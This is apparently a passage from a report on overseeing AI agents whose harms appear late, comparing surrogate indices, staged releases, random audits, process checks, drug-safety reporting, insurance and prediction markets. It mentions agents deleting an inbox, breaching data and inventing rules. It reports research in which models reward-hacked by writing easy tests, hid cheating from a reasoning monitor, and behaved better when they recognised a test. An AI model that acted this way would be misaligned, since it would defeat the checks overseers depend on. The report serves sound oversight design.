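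A quick signal is more useful when the action can be undone. Faster detection saves a trading firm money because the firm can close the position. If an agent publishes a customer's medical records, most of the harm may happen at once, and finding out within a minute would help only a little more than finding out within a day. Companies need checks before such actions, because even an excellent daily figure would come too late.

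Holmstrom and Milgrom give a second reason for separating duties, besides preventing fraud. They find that firms should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, so that a strong reward for the first doesn't draw effort from the second. A trading firm does roughly this when it pays traders partly by profit and product control staff by other standards. A company could likewise have one agent write code to pass tests and another review it for security, under instructions that never mention the test score. However, two agents built on the same model may share blind spots, as Anthropic suspected of its shopkeeper and chief executive agents.

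Legal liability is the hardest to transfer to AI agents. The threat of losing his career or his freedom, as Velissaris did, can deter a trader but not a program. Liability therefore has to fall on the people who build, sell or use the agent, who can respond by limiting what it may do. The chief executive's yearly certificate under the American market access rule is a model for making one person answer for those limits. Liability deters least when harm is spread thinly, because a victim who loses a few dollars has little reason to sue.

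## Substitutes where no daily price exists

Permission limits and separate checkers can contain a general agent's mistakes, but its owner still needs to know whether the work is turning out well. In other fields where harm appears late, is scattered or has no price, people have developed measures that each provide part of the information that daily profit and loss provides in trading.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

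A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome, as tumour size stands in for survival in cancer trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. Their method needs an experiment that has recorded only early results, and older records that contain both early and late results. It has three steps:

1. Use the older records to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and from people's starting characteristics.
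2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's prediction is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

With random assignment and a linear formula, this reduces to:

estimated late effect = γ₁ × effect on early outcome 1 + γ₂ × effect on early outcome 2 + …

Each γ is the weight on an early outcome, estimated from older records. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new customer-support agent will cause more customers to leave within a year. In its records, customers who had to write twice about a problem were 4 percentage points more likely to leave, and those who complained were 10 points more likely. In a month's trial, the agent raises repeat contacts by 5 points and lowers complaints by 1 point. The predicted increase in departures is 0.04 × 5 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 points, or 1,000 extra departures per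 million customers.

The estimate is right only under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Whether a person received the treatment is as good as random, given what the researchers know about them.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes in the formula. This fails if the agent politely gives wrong advice that customers discover a year later.
- **Comparability.** The early outcomes predict the late one equally well in the experiment and the older records. This fails if customers complain less readily to a machine than to a person.

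Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed 5,445 people for nine years. They hid the late results and predicted them with a formula fitted to data on 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares the index with the assumption that the early effect will last.

| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment if the early effect lasts | Effect predicted by the surrogate index |
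|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The true average effect over nine years was 6.4 points, so six quarters of data were enough for a good prediction. But Athey and colleagues could tell this only because they had the nine-year results. Their test of comparability also failed at six quarters, although the discrepancy was only about one point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so they don't show whether the programme helped.

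There is some support from business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue after the first month. Online platforms use simpler versions, often just the early value of the measure they care about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, gives an example from Netflix, where decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

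Two months is short compared with the delays in harm from software or advice. Sigerson and colleagues also describe an experiment where Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The participants considered such reversals rare, but noted that public evidence is scarce and that teams tend to end bad experiments early, which leaves little data on harmful changes.

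An index can also fail because something unmeasured drives both the early and the late outcome. People with more free time, for example, use a service more now and are also more likely to stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such a hidden cause can make the index overstate the long-term effect, and that short-term use can rise while long-term retention falls.

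Optimising the early measure may break its link with the late one, much as a bonus on one task draws effort from others. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that knows activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and so sends users a notification every seven days. An AI agent could do something similar if its instructions mentioned the index.

Comparability is probably the weakest assumption for general agents. A company's year-old records cover mistakes made by people or an earlier model, and a new model may fail differently. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", so a company should keep a random share of the work away from the agent for a year or more, even if it uses early measures to make decisions in the meantime.

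### Staged release and error budgets

Software companies often release a change to 1% of users, then to 10%, and then to everyone. They compare failure counts in the old and new versions, and they stop or go back if failures rise.

Many teams combine this with an error budget, a practice that Google's engineers popularised. The budget is the number of failures the team will accept in a period:

error budget = (1 − reliability target) × number of requests

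With a reliability target of 99.9% and 10 million requests a month, the error budget is 10,000 failed requests. If a release uses half of that in a day, the team has a numerical reason to stop it. Once the budget is gone, the team normally stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the budget recovers. The budget works much like a trader's monthly loss limit, measured in failures instead of money.

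Releasing a new version in stages helps most when failures take time to show. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and a new version raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. By the 5% and 80% standard used earlier, the company needs about 8,000 tasks to detect the change. That takes eight days if the new version handles 1% of the work, or two hours if it handles all of it. Either way, there are about eight extra failures. But if each failure takes five days to come to light, a full release produces about 500 extra failures before the first report, while a 1% release produces five.

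In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If the company had started with 1% of them and waited an hour, the number would have been closer to 85,000.

A two-week rollout stage can't reveal a fault that takes six months to appear. It may also miss harm that occurs only at scale, such as many agents selling the same token at once. An error budget counts every failure equally, so a company that allows 40 wrong refunds a month needs a separate rule that allows no leaks of medical records.

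### Random audits

An audit can find harm that nobody reports. The company draws a random sample of the agent's actions, and someone with enough time and knowledge judges each one. The company can then estimate how often the agent does harm.

If a share p of actions is harmful and an auditor recognises a harmful action with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is:

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

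For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/(p × d).

| Share of actions that are harmful | Audits needed if auditors recognise all harm | Audits needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 60,000 |

At ten minutes each, 3,000 audits take 500 hours. If they find no harm, that supports the claim that fewer than one action in 1,000 does recognisable harm, but it doesn't show that the agent is harmless.

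The delay depends on what share of actions the company audits. If it audits 1% and recognises all harm, each harmful action has a 1% chance of discovery, so the agent will do harm about 100 times, on average, before an audit finds the first case, however rare the harm is. That delay is tolerable for small billing errors, but auditing at this rate is useless for catching a single disastrous action. OpenAI's Medicare breach was one episode among what may have been billions of runs, so 3,000 random audits would almost certainly have missed it.

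Auditors can find many more harmful actions if they know where harm is likely. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and eight of those ten are among the 500 actions that delete data or contact outsiders. Auditing 100 of the 10,000 at random finds a harmful action about once every ten days. Auditing 100 of the 500 at random finds an average of 1.6 a day. The company should still audit some of the other 9,500 at random, because its idea of where harm is likely may be wrong.

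The agent must also be unable to tell which actions an auditor will see, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. This is easier when auditors work from records afterwards.

### Where to spend scarce review

Many companies review an agent's output before using it and need to decide how much to check. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a June paper by an independent researcher, offers a mathematical treatment. The inputs are the share of outputs that the agent gets right unaided, the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, and the quality the company wants. The amount of review needed is:

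share to review = (target − share right unaided) / (share wrong unaided × catch rate)

In the paper's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors, and the target is 80% correct. The company must then review 0.25 / (0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%, of all outputs, so it may save little by delegating. Reviewing every output would raise quality to only about 84%, so a target of 85% would require a better agent or better reviewers.

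Azevedo also derives a rule for dividing reviewed work among types of task, which gives the largest share to tasks that the agent gets right about 75% of the time. Reviewers seldom find anything to correct in tasks that the agent nearly always gets right, and most of the work needs redoing in tasks that it usually gets wrong. But the rule treats all errors as equally bad, so a company that followed it literally could give little review to a task that the agent gets right 99.9% of the time, even if the remaining errors were ruinous.

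The more useful finding is that review can hide a decline in the agent's accuracy. Suppose reviewers check everything and catch 70% of errors. If the agent's unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the accuracy of the finished work falls only from 94% to 88%. A manager who looks only at finished work will underestimate the decline and may give the agent more freedom when it has become less reliable. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends recording quality before and after correction. Trading firms already do something similar when they compare a trader's own estimate with product control's official figure.

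The paper assumes that the agent doesn't adapt to the reviewer and that the catch rate stays fixed. In the 80% example, if the agent's errors become harder to spot and the catch rate drops below about 56%, no amount of review will reach the target. Azevedo acknowledges that his tests are simulations built on the same assumptions, plus one partly reconstructed software workflow, and that he did not compare his rule with strong alternatives. The formula is best used with a pessimistic catch rate to check whether a plan is feasible.

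### Checking how the work was done

A supervisor who can't judge the result may still be able to judge the steps. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Ought, a non-profit research laboratory that was building an AI research assistant, proposed dividing a task into steps that people understand and judging each step, instead of training a system on its final results. Its main reasons were that long-range questions, such as which policy will work best over decades, provide too few results to learn from, and that a system that learns only from results has an incentive to game whatever measures them.

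Later research supports part of the argument. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary training on the final result taught the model to write tests that were too easy. The model did not learn to do this when the reward for each step depended instead on an overseer's judgement of how useful that step would be, with no feedback from the final result. The method depends on the overseer recognising good steps in advance, so the model may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

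Reading an agent's written reasoning takes less effort than other ways of checking its process. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that an AI monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when they trained the model too hard against reasoning that revealed cheating, it kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. A company should therefore be wary of using the same monitor both to detect misconduct and to train the agent against it.

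Checking facts is more reliable than checking explanations. The memecoin agents' written reasons revealed invented rules but not the models' preference for animal names. Two Sigma's database, by contrast, showed which parameters its models were using, regardless of what anyone said about them.

Process checks can be nearly immediate, but they provide no common unit for comparing faults. A log may record that an agent opened 40 files it didn't need and skipped one approval, and the supervisor still has to decide which is worse. Careful steps can also lead to a bad result when nobody understands the task well enough to know which steps matter, as in Ouchi's example of a research laboratory.

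### Watching medicines after approval

Drug regulators have decades of experience with harm that is discovered late. A trial before approval usually includes a few thousand people at most, so it can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. After approval, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harm. Regulators search these reports for combinations of medicine and illness that appear more often than expected.

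One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of the medicine's reports that mention the illness / share of other medicines' reports that mention it

If 40 of 1,000 reports about a new medicine mention liver damage, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other medicines, the ratio is 4% / 0.5%, or 8. Statisticians often treat a ratio of at least 2 as a reason to investigate if there are at least three cases and the result passes a statistical test for chance. The calculation works even if nobody knows how many people took the medicine. It can't show that the medicine caused the liver damage, because other factors, such as news coverage, can prompt more reports.

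The system works, but often slowly. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, the agency later issued a safety communication or added a prominent warning, or the manufacturer withdrew the product. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

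| Product | Harm | Time from US approval or authorisation to action |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine | Rare blood clots with a low platelet count | 45 days (pause in April 2021) |
| RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine | A bowel obstruction in infants | About 11 months (suspension in July 1999) |
| Vioxx, a painkiller | Heart attacks and strokes | About 5 years and 4 months (withdrawal in September 2004) |

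The vaccine pause followed six reported cases among more than 6.8 million doses, which were enough to raise an alarm because the illness was so unusual. Heart attacks are common among older people who take painkillers, so doctors had little reason to blame Vioxx when a patient had one. A trial published in 2000 had found heart attacks in 0.4% of its Vioxx patients and 0.1% of those on another drug, but the manufacturer attributed the gap to a protective effect of the other drug. As with trading strategies, harm took longer to detect when it was harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

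A similar system for AI agents would need a place to report harm, a record of which model and version caused it, and someone who reads the reports. The last is easy to neglect, as OpenAI's message to a public security inbox in Australia showed. Reporting would work best for unusual harm, such as an agent breaking into another organisation, and worst for a small rise in ordinary mistakes. The typical lag of four years is longer than most AI models stay in use, so a warning might arrive after the company had replaced the model. The warning would still be useful if the replacement had the same fault.

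### Liability and insurance

A court can put a price on harm, but it does so from the evidence in a single case, usually long after the event. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* gives two examples. A judge ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking at least $110 million from Google over an allegedly defamatory AI summary, an amount that a court would still have to accept.

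The price a company expects to pay depends on the legal rules. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that whoever is responsible pays even if they weren't careless. It also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses and higher punitive damages to address disasters too large to insure. Courts could use punitive damages in a smaller case to charge a company for the risk of a disaster while it still has the money to pay.

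Insurance turns expected losses into a price in advance. In its simplest form:

premium = chance of a loss × average size of the loss + costs and profit

If each of an insurer's 1,000 clients has a 2% chance a year of losing $500,000, the expected annual loss is $10,000 per client. The insurer can estimate that risk much faster than a single client can, because it pools their records. Distinguishing a 2% annual risk from a 4% one, at 5% significance and 80% power, takes about 390 years of one client's records, or one year of records from 390 similar clients. The premium may therefore be informative even to a buyer who never claims.

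Specialist cover has begun to appear:

- AIUC, a start-up that launched in July 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance (Fortune (2025) reported its plans).
- Armilla and the insurer Chaucer offer a separate AI policy with total limits of $25 million or more per organisation. It covers losses from wrong outputs, underperforming models and agents' actions where no cyber event has occurred.
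- Cowbell's policy for smaller US businesses, available from January 2027, covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority, skips a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

Insurance prices for AI agents rest on little evidence so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced and spread across existing policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that governments license independent verifiers to replace what it calls "guesswork" in underwriting. Even a well-documented loss can be hard to interpret. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li describes how the agent OpenClaw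 deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and notes that reconstructing what the agent did and why was not straightforward.

Insurers can instead base premiums on a client's controls. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that permission limits, human approvals, monitoring and audit trails will matter more. The premium would then be a check on the company's process, expressed as a price. It might reward a company more for buying the controls on the insurer's form than for preventing harm, at least until enough claims show which controls work.

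Many companies use the same few AI models, so their losses from AI agents may also occur at the same time. In the example with 1,000 clients, independent losses would total about $10 million a year, usually give or take a few million. If instead a shared fault hit all the clients at once, every 50 years on average, the expected annual cost would be the same, but the insurer would owe $500 million in one go. AIUC, which has an interest in selling cover, estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion, equal to the full limits of 4,000 policies at $25 million each. GovAI suggests special instruments for such losses, including catastrophe bonds and government support.

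Insurance policies are also weak on late and scattered harm, where a substitute is most needed. Cyber Daily notes that a loss may come from an agent's long-running mistake on systems it is allowed to use, without any specific incident. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the victim's cyber insurance may well pay, according to the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). The agent's operator is less likely to be covered, because its policy for professional errors generally requires someone to allege a wrongful act by the company. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that customers and developers will blame each other, so the price each sees may be too low.

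### Prediction markets

A prediction market gets a price from people who bet on an event. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a regulator finds by the end of next year that a company's agent leaked personal data. If it trades at 6 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 6%. If the company expects such a leak to cost $5 million, a price rise from 2 to 6 cents means its expected loss has risen from $100,000 to $300,000. The traders estimate the probability from whatever they know, but the company has to estimate the cost.

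Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third firm. The markets' forecasts had up to 25% less squared error than those of the firms' experts, despite some optimism among employees. They covered outcomes such as sales and product launches, which the firms would soon know for certain. A contract on whether harm occurred would pay out only if someone discovered the harm, so a trader who correctly suspected hidden harm could still lose the bet.

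Markets on slow or unlikely events also attract few traders. With safe interest at 5%, a certain dollar in five years is worth 78 cents today, so traders need a good return to leave money in a long contract. The best-informed traders may be the company's own staff, who might bet on harm they could prevent or keep quiet about it to protect their bets. An agent with access to money could also place bets, so the company would have to bar it from the market.

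### How the substitutes score

The table shows how each substitute rates on the five properties of a good signal. The ratings are judgements based on the assumption that the company runs each substitute competently.

| Substitute | Prompt | One unit | Clear against noise | Hard for the agent to alter | Covers the harm that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index | Weeks to months | Yes, the late outcome's own unit | With large trials | Poor if the agent optimises the early measures | Only harm that passes through those measures |
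| Staged release and error budget | Minutes to weeks | Yes, failures | Good for frequent failures | Good if separate software counts them | Only failures that appear during a stage |
| Random audits | Days to months | A count that ignores severity | Poor for rare harm | Good if the sample is secret | Whatever auditors recognise |
| Process checks | Seconds to days | No | Good for clear breaches | Good for logs, weaker for explanations | Harm that comes from visible bad steps |
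| Reports, as for medicines | Weeks to years | No | Good for unusual harm | Good, since outsiders report | Broad, but much goes unreported |
| Liability and insurance | Months to years | Yes, money | Poor for one company, better for a pool | Good, though the company can present itself well | Only losses that someone claims |
| Prediction markets | Hours, if people trade | Yes, a probability | Poor with few traders | Good if the agent can't bet | Only events that a contract names |

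The substitutes that arrive within minutes or days detect only harm that someone already knows how to count or recognise. Random audits are the main exception, because an expert can notice a kind of harm that nobody had listed. A company can also start them at once. If its support agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, the company could audit 100 of them at random, set a hard limit on refunds, and have people keep serving a comparison group of customers. Within a month, the audits would probably reveal a fault that occurs in one answer per 1,000. After a year, the comparison group could show whether the agent had driven customers away.
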